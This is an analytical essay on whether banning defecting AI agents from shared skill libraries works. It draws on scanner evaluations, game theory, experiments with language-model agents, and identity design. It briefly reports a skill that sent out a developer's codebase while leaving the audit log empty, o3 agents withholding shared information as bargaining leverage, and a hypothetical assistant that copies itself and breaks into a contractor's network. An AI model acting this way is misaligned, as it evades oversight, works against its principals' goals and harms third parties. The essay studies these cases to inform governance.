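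To check the scanners' verdicts, two reviewers with software security experience examined a sample of skills without seeing them. Only 276 skills could be matched exactly to archived files, and the reviewers judged 180 of those. After discussing their disagreements, they flagged 69 as raising a definite concern and needing human review, which is a lower bar than malice.

| Scanner | Concerning skills caught (sensitivity) | Acceptable skills wrongly flagged | Flags that were right (precision) |
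|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |

The scanner that caught the most also raised the most false alarms. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. Xiong and Zhang weighted these rates to represent the 276 skills, which may differ from the rest of the registry.

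Download counts, stars and five other simple features also gave no consistent indication of which skills would remain listed. Nearly 78% of listings had no stars or comments, even though 85% of the readable skills contained signs of privileged actions such as running commands or using the network.

Even a perfect skill scanner would leave the main problem unsolved, because scanners examine skills rather than the conduct of agents. A clean scan of the translation skill doesn't show whether a particular operator uses it for fraud. Evidence of fraud would have to come from complaints, the logs of hosted tools or investigations, and logs can miss a great deal. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a test by the security company Mitiga in which a skill sent out a developer's entire codebase and left the audit log empty.

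### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the managers have a detector that catches 60% of defectors and wrongly flags only 5% of honest agents. None of the three scanners did that well on both measures. In the ecosystem of 1,000 agents with 50 defectors, the detector flags 30 defectors and about 48 of the 950 honest agents. Fewer than four in ten flagged agents are defectors, and 20 defectors go undetected.

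Most of the flags are wrong because honest agents are so much more numerous. If *p* is the share of agents that defect, *d* the share of defectors that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest agents that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* at 5%, this comes to 39%. If a fifth of agents defected, 75% of the same detector's flags would be right, but if one in a hundred did, only 11% would be. The effect of *p* also helps explain why the scanners had fairly good precision in Xiong and Zhang's sample, where more than a third of the skills deserved a flag. If the language-model scanner had the same error rates on agents, and 5% of agents defected, only about 15% of its flags would be right. A policy that deters defection reduces the share of flags that are right, because it lowers *p*.

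A second check can help a lot, but the result depends on how the managers combine the two checks. The table assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first.

| Rule | Defectors flagged | Honest agents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 30 | 48 | 39% |
| Both checks must flag the agent, with independent errors | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Either check is enough, with independent errors | 42 | 93 | 31% |
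| Both must flag the agent, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 18 | 24 | 43% |

Excluding an agent only when both checks flag it almost eliminates false exclusions, but 32 of the 50 defectors keep their access. Excluding an agent when either check flags it catches most of the defectors, but also flags nearly a tenth of honest agents. The last row shows why agreement between two similar detectors should not be treated as proof. If one flags an unusual but lawful business, the other may well flag it too.

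The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, propose such a check for skills. A language model first reads the skill for signs of harmful intent. If both the model and a separate marketplace scanner flag the skill, the system runs it in a sealed environment and records what it does. The system changes the verdict from "suspicious" to "malicious" only if the record contains a specific harmful action. For agents, the equivalent might be examining the transactions behind a statistical warning or contacting the supposed victims.

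This procedure can confirm a suspicion but cannot catch cases that the first stage missed. Hossain and colleagues found that simpler detection methods missed up to 89% of malicious skills. A trial run can also happen too early to reveal harmful behavior. Air Security's skill would probably have passed one during its review because the harmful instructions weren't on the web page yet.

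## Whether losing access changes behaviour

The third premise of the case for exclusion is that cutting off a correctly identified defector's access to a shared library either discourages defection or limits the harm the defector can do. Economists and biologists have mostly studied the first effect, using a simple game about contributing to something everyone shares.

### When excluding others pays

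In a public goods game, each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the contents and divides the result equally among all the players, including any who contributed nothing. A player who starts with *e* tokens and contributes *c* finishes with

*e* − *c* + *rC* / *n*

where *C* is the group's total contribution, *r* is the multiplier and *n* is the number of players. The multiplier is larger than 1 but smaller than *n*, so the group earns most when everyone contributes, while each player earns most by contributing nothing.

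With five players, one token each and a multiplier of 3, everyone finishes with 3 tokens if they all contribute. If one holds back, the four contributors finish with 2.4 each and the free rider with 3.4. If nobody contributes, they all finish with 1.

If a contributor can shut the free rider out before the organiser divides the pot, the same 12 tokens go to four players instead of five, and each contributor gets 3 instead of 2.4. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) presents a model based on this effect. Excluders in the model pay a cost for each free rider they remove, but they gain overall if that cost is smaller than the extra share. By contrast, a player who imposes a fine ends up poorer.

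Exclusion can spread even from a single player. A lone excluder among four free riders keeps all of its own tripled token, and earns more than they do if each removal costs less than 0.5. Players in the model tend to copy whoever earns more, so others start excluding too. When each attempt at exclusion succeeded only half the time, Sasaki and Uchida's simulations still sustained cooperation at a cost of 0.18 per free rider, but not at 0.28.

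This advantage exists only because the players divide a fixed pot, so excluding one leaves more for the rest. A skill file can serve every agent without leaving less for the others. In the example of 1,000 agents that each get 10 units from a library, shutting out the 50 defectors still leaves the other 950 with 10 units each. If the library were instead a crowded server that could produce only 10,000 units in total, each remaining agent's share would rise to about 10.5. For most skills, then, excluding someone burdens whoever does it without increasing their share, so members have little reason to volunteer. Excluding agents from a hosted tool that slows down under heavy use still gives the others some advantage.

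Sasaki and Uchida also assume that players can spot free riders with almost no loss of payoff. They note that if monitoring does lower payoffs, contributors who don't monitor earn more than excluders, and full cooperation is no longer stable.

*Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) models groups of five that play ten rounds on average. Monitoring the others reduces an excluder's payoff by 0.1, and each free rider it removes reduces it by another 0.4. A removed player misses all the remaining rounds. The population cycles as excluders displace free riders, contributors who don't lose payoff to monitoring displace the excluders, and free riders then return because hardly anyone is watching. A pool that relies on volunteers to report defectors could easily have the same problem, since monitoring looks like wasted effort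 after a year with few defections.

In this model, cooperation is highest when excluders act in the first round. With these costs, excluders can wait until the eighth round at the latest, according to Liu and colleagues' formula. If they act later, free riders have already collected most of the benefits, and the population ends in complete defection.

Excluders do much better when players have fixed neighbours. Szolnoki and Chen (2017), in *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game*, placed players on a grid. Excluders competing only with free riders could win even when they had to give up nearly seven times a normal contribution to clear a group of four free riders. When the grid also held ordinary contributors, who don't exclude anyone, the limit rose to more than nine times. Just above that limit, all three types coexisted in another cycle. Operators who download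 from a large registry have no fixed neighbours, so they probably can't rely on this advantage.

### The deterrence condition

Paid managers can solve the problem of who does the excluding. They still need a threat that outweighs the temptation to defect.

Consider an operator who could gain *g* from one defection. The managers detect it with probability *p* and then exclude the operator permanently, starting in the next period. Access is worth *v* per period, compared with the operator's best alternative. The operator values one unit in the next period as much as *d* units now, where *d* is below 1 because people are impatient and may not stay in business. The value of the lost access is

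*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv* / (1 − *d*)

The operator loses this amount only if the managers detect the defection, so defection does not pay if

*g* < *p* · *dv* / (1 − *d*)

With *v* = 10, *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.6, the limit is 54 units. An operator who would gain 40 from a fraud does better to stay honest, while one who would gain 100 does better to commit it. The limit is the same for an operator who plans to cheat in every period until the managers notice, because the operator faces the same choice each period.

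The condition depends on the defector's gain, not the harm, so the threat of losing access can deter even a very harmful fraud if the defector gains little from it. But the limit is sensitive to all the other factors.

| Change to the example | Largest gain the threat outweighs |
|---|---|
| No change | 54 |
| The managers detect 30% of defections instead of 60% | 27 |
| Exclusion ends after five periods | 22 |
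| The operator cares much less about the future (*d* = 0.5) | 6 |
| The managers withhold only the flaw-finding tool, worth 1 unit | 5.4 |
| The managers also exclude 5% of honest operators every period | 34 |

The last row shows a cost of false exclusion that is easy to miss. If *f* is the chance that an honest operator loses access in a given period, the limit becomes

(*p* − *f*) · *dv* / (1 − *d*(1 − *f*))

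When honest agents can be wrongly flagged, good conduct does less to protect access, and access is worth less because the operator may lose it anyway. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest agents would therefore weaken the threat by more than a third, and would also directly harm the people it shuts out.

*v* also differs between operators, and is lowest for those whose agents already know the work. An operator who can soon return under a new name loses only a few periods of access. If an operator has already downloaded a skill, they lose only its later versions.

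### Evidence from people

People respond to the threat of expulsion, at least in laboratories. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, let group members vote to expel one another. Contributions rose to nearly the players' full endowments, and the groups did better than groups without the vote. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010), in *Ostracism and the provision of a public good*, kept the same players together and also found that ostracism raised contributions. Average earnings rose too, even though expulsions made the groups smaller.

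These conditions make a threat more likely to work. Liu and colleagues point out that players in such experiments can identify free riders from recorded names and decisions, which puts *p* close to 1. The managers of an open registry have no comparable records.

File-sharing networks provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Free Riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) sampled a day's traffic on a network that let anyone download without contributing. Nearly 70% of users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. On BitTorrent, a later file-sharing system, some private communities expel members who upload too little compared with what they download. *Public and Private BitTorrent Communities* (Meulpolder and colleagues, 2010) measured about half a million users in five communities and found far better download performance in the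 private ones.

Part of that difference may come from selection, since the private communities often admit people by invitation and so attract keener members. Members also have a direct interest in removing free riders, because one person's use of upload capacity leaves less for everyone else. The evidence supports exclusion as a way to make people contribute to a crowded resource, but it is much less informative about whether losing access to a library would stop someone from defrauding strangers.

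### Experiments with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested six language models from 2024 and 2025, each told to maximise its own points, in four games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. It then added mechanisms that make cooperation a sensible choice even for a selfish player, and reported the results on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

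| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.072 |
| Reputation with long histories | Partners change, and players also see the records of a partner's past partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation with short histories | Partners change, and players see only a partner's own recent games | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember recent rounds | 0.587 |
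| Mediation | Players can let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.801 |

None of these mechanisms is exclusion, because no player could refuse to deal with another or remove one from the game. Repetition comes closest, since a player can respond to defection by withdrawing its own cooperation. Tewolde also warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the scores apply only to the particular implementations tested, and another version of reputation might do better.

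Still, the weak results for reputation are discouraging, because agents in an open ecosystem mostly deal with strangers. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. Oddly, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In a real ecosystem, this would reward a defector for starting again under a new name.

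The models also did not seem to weigh the future as the deterrence condition assumes. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round from 70% to 90%, which nearly quadruples *d*/(1 − *d*) if players have no other reason to discount the future. Under repetition, cooperation barely changed. Under reputation, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

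#### Fines and rewards

Other experiments have let agents punish one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that are now well out of date, but its design is informative. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy chose to join either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend a token to add one token to another member's earnings or to take away three.

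Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the study was based on. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, gave 5.4 tokens and chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models were worse at cooperating. That contrast has since faded. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, recent models defected almost every time when there was no mechanism to encourage cooperation, whether or not they reasoned first.

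The finding about group choice may be the more lasting one. Agents inclined to defect can move to a pool without sanctions, and if that pool is nearly as good, *v* is small. People in the original experiment moved the other way, and about 93% had joined the group with sanctions by the end. They also punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model in the study preferred rewards.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no gain from punishment. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, with or without a stage in which they could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

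Some agents punished the most generous players, which would discourage contributing. The agents also showed almost no sign of retaliating after someone punished them, and most carried on as usual when told a round was the last. These behaviours suggest that the agents were not working out the consequences of their choices. Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger and newer models. Teo's software recorded any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment, which makes the agents look more lenient than they were.

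*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite, but communication between the agents explains most of the effect. In groups with a manager, one of the five agents could reward and punish the others. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of its turns without a manager and in 100% with one. However, only agents in the groups with a manager could talk to each other. In a separate test, communication alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%.

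Mixed groups allow a fairer comparison because they could talk in both conditions. Removing the manager reduced cooperation by 0.5 percentage points in the one mix without Alibaba's Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, and by 9 to 19.5 points in the five mixes that included it. A manager with the power to punish and reward seems to help when a group contains a persistent defector. However, four copies of Claude kept cooperation at 99.5% alongside one copy of Qwen without a manager.

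#### When sharing is free

Agents sometimes fail to cooperate even when they have nothing to gain by defecting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information carried no penalty, the sender kept its own copy, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked for what it needed and always answered requests completed 204 tasks. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 completed about 34, or 17% of the program's total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

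To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the maximum when software answered every request automatically, so it clearly understood the task, but only 15% when software made the requests and o3 just had to answer them. The agents were holding information back, and in their written reasoning they often described it as something to bargain with.

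Paying o3 a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information it sent nearly tripled its output. This is some of the best evidence that incentives can change an agent's conduct, although the researchers offered a reward rather than threatening to take something away. Spelling out the right procedure, without payment, raised output by 83%. When an agent fails to share, managers should therefore try clearer instructions before treating the failure as defection.

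The experiments give only weak support for the claim that agents themselves will respond to the threat of exclusion. Some respond to payments and agreements, and a few to a manager, but none of these experiments tested threatening an agent with the loss of a tool it needed.

### Agents without memory

Many agents begin each job with no memory of the last one. Such an agent can't remember losing access and has no future access to protect. In the deterrence condition its *d* is zero, so the threat of losing access can't outweigh any gain from misbehaving, and on this view punishing the agent is pointless.

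The objection holds for the running instance, but the operator has a memory and can change how the agent behaves. A pool's rules can also supply some of the memory the agent lacks.

The threat of exclusion can make an operator more careful even if the operator intends no harm and the agent doesn't know about the threat. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of misbehaving in the coming period, the managers would detect this 60% of the time, and the operator would lose 90 units if permanently excluded. The expected loss is 5.4 units, so the operator should be willing to spend up to that much on a safeguard that prevents the misbehaviour.

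Operators can also respond by dropping agents that do badly. Tewolde and colleagues simulated something similar by letting the models that earned more become more common. With repeated interaction, the score rose from 0.587 to 0.992 without any model learning. With no mechanism, it fell from 0.072 to 0.021. Such selection favours good conduct only where good conduct earns more, so exclusion would have to reduce operators' returns enough to change which agents they keep.

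Some operators will not change their behaviour to keep access. A criminal may expect a single theft to bring in 500 units, far above the limit of 54, or may plan to disappear next week. Exclusion can still contain the harm, because an agent cannot use a hosted tool that blocks its calls, whether or not the agent has a memory.

Suppose each defector causes 100 units of harm per period with the flaw-finding tool and 40 without it. Withholding the tool from 30 defectors would prevent 1,800 units of harm per period, even if it deterred nobody. If the translation skill raises each defector's harm only from 95 to 100 units, withholding it from the same 30 would prevent 150 units per period.

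Deterrence and containment also call for different timing. Managers have to announce the rule in advance to deter operators, whereas containing harm requires quick action but no warning. A week's delay might barely weaken a permanent ban as a deterrent, but it could give a thief enough time to finish the theft.

### Excluding agents before they defect

If speed is so important for containment, managers may want to exclude agents that seem likely to defect before they have done anything wrong. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) suggests how this could go. It simulates prehistoric hunter-gatherers using language-model agents that can hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each run starts with two agents of each of four kinds. Selfish agents care only for themselves, kin-focused agents for their families, reciprocal agents for those who return the favour, and universal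 agents for everyone.

In one setting, food was scarce and every agent could see the others' types. Kin-focused agents sometimes attacked selfish ones pre-emptively, and selfish agents attacked each other as dangerous rivals. Selfish agents survived in one of the four runs and kin-focused agents in none. Reciprocal agents, which shared food with cooperators and excluded free riders from their coalitions, survived in three.

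This is thin evidence against striking first, because there were only four runs and killings were rare. Kin-focused agents also died out in all four runs of a different setting, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the agents' trouble organising hunts with little time to talk. The attacks may have had little to do with their failure.

In another setting, the researchers hid each agent's kind. This is closer to the position of a registry, whose operators do not start with accurate labels. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost useful partners. Reciprocal agents survived in two of the four runs, while universal agents, which helped everybody and so did not need to judge, survived in all four. Selfish agents died out every time because their aggression soon revealed them. Waiting to see how agents behaved was enough to identify the worst offenders,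 but in this world they had already harmed their victims by then.

The deterrence condition gives a stronger argument against excluding agents based on a prediction. The threat of exclusion works only because defecting makes exclusion more likely. If managers exclude an operator for belonging to a suspicious group, regardless of what that operator does, then *p* and *f* are equal and the limit falls to zero. The threat then gives an operator who expects to lose access anyway no reason to turn down the money from defecting.

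Managers can guard against dangerous uses without predicting who will defect. For example, they can limit the flaw-finding tool to code that the operator controls. This rule restricts honest newcomers too, but an honest operator can satisfy it, and it is based on the tool's danger rather than a guess about character. Managers could also act on an attempt, such as a request to attack a stranger's server, because even a failed attempt is conduct.

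## Identity: making an exclusion stick

An operator who loses access to a library can try to rejoin under another name. If that works, the ban changes almost nothing, even if the managers caught the right party and chose the right penalty. The fourth premise of the case for exclusion is therefore that a ban stays with the party responsible. This is harder with AI agents than with people, because an operator can copy, alter or restart an agent within minutes.

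### The price of a new name

Returning under a new name to escape a bad record is an identity reset, also known as whitewashing. In the running example, the threat of a permanent ban, which costs a defector 90 units of future access, outweighs gains below 54. Now suppose that a new identity costs *c* and restores full access at once. A banned operator loses either the future access or the price of a new identity, whichever is smaller, so defection does not pay if

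*g* < *p* · min(*c*, *dv* / (1 − *d*))

With *c* = 5 and *p* = 0.6, the limit falls from 54 units to 3. Making the library more valuable would not raise the limit, because the defector never loses more than 5. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 5. Managers who spend heavily on detectors while new accounts are nearly free therefore waste most of that money.

A ban also contains less harm if defectors can return quickly. In the earlier example, withholding the flaw-finding tool from 30 defectors prevented 1,800 units of harm per period. If a period is a month and each defector regains access after a day, the ban prevents about 60 units.

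*Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) applies the same reasoning to online communities. It models a community as a club that can refuse entry but that its own members can spoil through abuse. A member who considers misbehaving weighs the gain against the chance of detection, the difficulty of getting a new identity, and how much more good standing is worth than newcomer status. If new identities are easy to get, the community has to tolerate more abuse or treat every newcomer with suspicion. The model is theoretical and concerns people who post insults rather than agents that commit fraud, but it suggests a second way to make operators lose more from a ban. A library can give operators in good standing privileges that they cannot sell or move to a new account.

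### Dues for newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation a community can sustain when new names are free. Their model pairs the members of a large population at random in each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. After every round, a fraction *α* of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Players can look up the record attached to any name, but they can't tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

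When names are permanent, cooperation can be sustained by a mild rule under which players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. If players can change names for free, one can defect, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. A harsher rule that makes everyone defect forever after a single defection would remove the temptation, but one malicious player or one typing error would then end cooperation for the whole population.

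The rule that still works when players make mistakes is "paying your dues". Veterans cooperate with one another but sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. If a tenth of the players leave each round, then under Friedman and Resnick's formula, veterans defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. This is just enough that a player who defects and starts again as a newcomer loses as much as the defection gained. If a fraction *α* of the players leave each round, the dues reduce the population's total payoff by *α*/(2 − *α*) of what full cooperation would produce, which is about 5% when a tenth leave and 11% when a fifth leave.

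Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better, given a large population, rare but persistent mistakes and a turnover below 30%. An equilibrium is a pattern of play that no player can improve on by changing only their own behaviour. They observed that veterans must earn enough more than newcomers, on average, that nobody profits from defecting and coming back under a new name. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to take something from newcomers, because the pair still earns a total of 1, while two players who both defect earn nothing. Some mistreatment of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as names are free.

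Dues are common. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but shipped to established buyers immediately. A library could make newcomers wait five periods for access. A returning defector would then lose about 37 units of access as well as the 5 for the new identity, and the limit would rise from 3 to about 25.

This form of dues is wasteful, though. A veteran who defects against a newcomer gains something, but nobody gains when an honest newcomer goes without a skill file that could be copied for free. If a tenth of operators left and were replaced each period, about 41% of honest operators would be waiting for access at any time.

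### Entry fees and deposits

An entry fee makes newcomers' dues explicit and wastes less, because someone receives the money. Friedman and Resnick show that a suitable fee restores full cooperation if all players are alike.

Real players differ in wealth, so the same fee can be too high for some and too low for others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a tenth of the players leave each round, and wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A wealthy player gains 1 from a defection, so the fee has to exceed 100 to deter it. A poor player can expect to earn at most about 10 before leaving, so they will never pay that fee to join.

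The library has a similar problem. To restore the original limit of 54, a new identity would have to cost 90 units. A typical operator, who gets 10 units per period from access, would value permanent access at 100 and could just justify paying. The price would keep out anyone who gets less than 9 units per period, including many hobbyists and small firms, as well as operators who need the library for only a few weeks.

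A refundable deposit is easier on honest operators. The operator hands over 90 units, loses them if the managers find a defection, and otherwise gets them back on leaving. An honest operator gives up only the use of the money, as long as the managers make no mistakes. If they wrongly flag 5% of honest operators each period, an honest operator can expect to lose 4.5 units per period, almost half of what the library is worth. Friedman and Resnick also point out that a deposit requires an authority to decide who forfeits it, and that people on the internet often distrust such authorities. A library that already bans people has one, but a deposit gives it a financial reason to find defectors.

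### Names that cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a free pseudonym that its holder can't replace. An intermediary gives each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each community. People may still use ordinary names, but other players refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. Choosing the once-in-a-lifetime identifier therefore commits a person to keeping their record. In the model, this makes the mild rule work again, with nearly full cooperation and nobody priced out.

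Limiting each person to one name requires somebody to check that every applicant is a real person who hasn't applied before. An operator whom the managers ban by mistake can't return under a second name, so errors do more damage than they would if new names were easy to get. Operators can also get around the limit by paying other people to apply. If a stand-in charges 20 units, then *c* is 20 and the threat outweighs gains of only 12.

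### Many names at once

An identity reset means dropping one name and taking another, while a Sybil attack means using several names at the same time. Douceur analysed Sybil attacks on peer-to-peer networks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). These networks guard against faulty computers by spreading each job over several machines. One attacker who poses as many computers can control a large part of the network and defeat this safeguard.

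Even a publisher with no bad record to escape could have used three accounts to hide a rival's skill under ClawHub's three-report rule. Sybil attacks can also multiply quotas, since someone with ten accounts, each limited to ten tool calls a day, can make a hundred. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and streaming them from many fake accounts.

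The two problems are related because spare names make resets easier. A defector can open ten accounts today, wait out the five periods on all of them at once, and switch to the next whenever the managers ban one. A waiting period therefore gives little protection against someone who plans ahead. A fee works better because ten accounts cost ten times as much as one.

Douceur showed that without a logically centralised authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. An open ecosystem has no single owner to do the vouching. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by approach and found that about half either suggested certification by a trusted party or described the problem without solving it. An ecosystem could have several competing issuers,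 but they would need to share records to stop one operator from getting an identity from each.

### What an identity can be tied to

A name is only as durable as whatever stands behind it. For an AI agent there are at least five candidates.

| Identity tied to | How a banned operator gets a new one | Who else the ban may hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | Generates another for free | Nobody |
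| Model version | Switches to another model or retrains this one | Every honest operator using the model |
| Operator's account | Opens another or uses a spare | Colleagues who share the account |
| Verified person or company | Finds a stand-in or sets up a new company | Honest staff of a banned company |
| Deposit | Pays again | Nobody, but poorer operators may never join |

A key is a secret number that an agent can use to sign messages, so that others can tell they come from the same source as before. This protects an honest agent's good record from impostors, but it doesn't stop a defector from discarding a bad record, because the defector can easily generate a new key.

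Chan and colleagues propose two pieces of infrastructure, agent IDs and identity binding. An agent ID identifies one agent instance and can carry other information, such as certificates. If that agent splits a harmful job among several sub-agents, the ID can link them back to it. Existing labels do this poorly because a login token works for only one service and several users can share one internet address. Identity binding confirms who a person or company is, then links that identity to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find out who the driver is without revealing this to most people who see it.

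*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the link between an agent's actions and a responsible human "thin" identity. It argues that law will also need "thick" identity, which separates the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, because even a careful owner often can't foresee what an agent will do. The paper opens with a story that shows how hard this separation is. A user asks an assistant to improve the home internet connection, the assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and one of the agents breaks into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say whether one agent was involved or dozens.

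Arbel and colleagues' solution is an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its official actions would carry a certificate unique to the corporation. The AIs in charge would have reason to keep misbehaving agents away from the certificate, since they could lose the money and computing power they need through a lawsuit or theft. A ban would be a stronger penalty because the excluded corporation would have something to lose. The ban would still fail if the owner could move the assets to a new corporation, so the library would have to track the owner as well.

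Thin identity is usually enough for deciding who may use a library, because the managers can block every agent in a swarm working for the same person without counting them. But holding operators responsible for everything their agents do has limits. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that few legal systems make people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and that users may have little control over an agent with very general instructions.

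### Copies, forks and rollbacks

Suppose the managers ban an agent for sending false invoices. The next day its operator starts an identical copy on another server. The operator also creates a fork (a modified version that runs alongside the original), restores last month's version from a backup, and retrains the model to produce a fourth version. If the ban applies only to the original instance, all four can carry on. If it applies to a digital fingerprint of the agent's files, it covers the exact copy but not any version with even one changed line.

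*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses the problem by tracking ancestry. In its opening example, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two improved successors. If each passes inspection and inherits the full permission, the pair can spend 200, although nobody approved that. The proposed system gives every version a new serial number and records its parent. A fork divides the parent's remaining allowance among its children. Cancelling an ancestor's permission also cuts off all descendants that depend on it, including any that were offline at the time. A descendant can continue only with a new grant from an independent source. A restored backup gets a new serial number, and restoring it does not bring back spent budgets or cancelled permissions.

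Zhu and Wang proved that these guarantees hold under stated assumptions, and their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases. An especially important assumption here is that the registry knows every agent's ancestry. A company can enforce this on its own servers, but in an open ecosystem, a banned operator can copy an agent's files to a new machine and register the copy as having no parent. Ancestry records therefore help honest operators and prevent agents from inheriting permissions by accident, but a dishonest operator can evade them unless the registry also verifies who is registering.

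Whether a version should inherit the exclusion depends on why the managers imposed it. A ban for deliberate misconduct should apply to any version the same operator runs, while a suspension for a fault should apply only to versions that have the fault, whoever runs them.

| What happens to the agent | Ban for the operator's fraud | Suspension for a fault in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same operator runs a copy | Applies | Applies |
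| Another operator runs a copy | Does not apply | Applies until someone repairs the copy |
| Operator forks it | Applies to both versions | Applies to each version that has the fault |
| Operator restores an old version | Applies | Ends if a check shows the old version is sound |
| Operator retrains the model | Applies | Ends if a check shows the retraining worked |

The second row is likely to cause the most disputes. If a small business downloads the fraudster's scaffold because it handles invoices well, banning the business would punish it for using somebody else's code. But the fraudster could also hand the agent to a friend and keep collecting the money. To tell these cases apart, the managers would need evidence of who controls the new agent, such as who pays for its computing time.

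If an attacker has hijacked an agent, a backup from before the first visible misconduct could already contain the planted instruction, so the managers should be cautious about rolling back to it. If the agent has been retrained, they have to test the behaviour that led to the suspension, because the new model can still have the same weakness. The operator can reasonably supply the evidence, since the operator wants the access back.

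### Old records and records for sale

An agent with a lasting identity also has a lasting record. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist permanently. They cite economics research on both sides. Records let strangers punish bad conduct, which sustains cooperation, but erasing old entries can sometimes leave people better off. Erasure can also keep customers from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. A permanent record makes little sense for an agent whose model, scaffold and operator have all changed since the offence.

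If agents can trade their records, an operator leaving the business can sell an account with five clean years behind it. The prospect of a sale gives the operator a reason to behave well until the last day, when exclusion would no longer be a threat. But the buyer may be a fraudster who wants a new identity. The cost *c* of getting one is then the market price of a clean account, and the fraudster avoids any waiting period for newcomers. A library that relies on bans should probably prohibit transfers of standing, or at least reset an account's standing when its operator changes.

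### Privacy

Tying agents to people creates privacy and security risks for those people. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight. A browsing history would show visits to airline websites, whereas the agent's instructions might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller is hiding from an employer. If every service sees the same identifier, the services can combine their data on the traveller, even if none of them has the traveller's name. Chan and colleagues add that thieves could steal the identity data, that whistleblowers might stay silent, and that attackers could use agent IDs to pick out valuable targets.

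South Korea's experience with checking people's identities suggests that these drawbacks can be serious and the benefits modest. The country required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, and to keep the information. According to Makridis, comments declined, but there was no convincing evidence that malicious posts fell substantially. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012.

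Managers don't need a name to enforce a ban, however. They only need to know that a banned operator can't come back. Friedman and Resnick describe how an intermediary could guarantee this using a blind signature, a method of signing a message without seeing it:

1. The operator creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, to serve as a pseudonym.
2. The operator disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, and sends it to the intermediary with a request signed under the operator's real identity.
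3. The intermediary checks that this person has never had a pseudonym for this library, then signs the disguised key.
4. The operator removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the public key.

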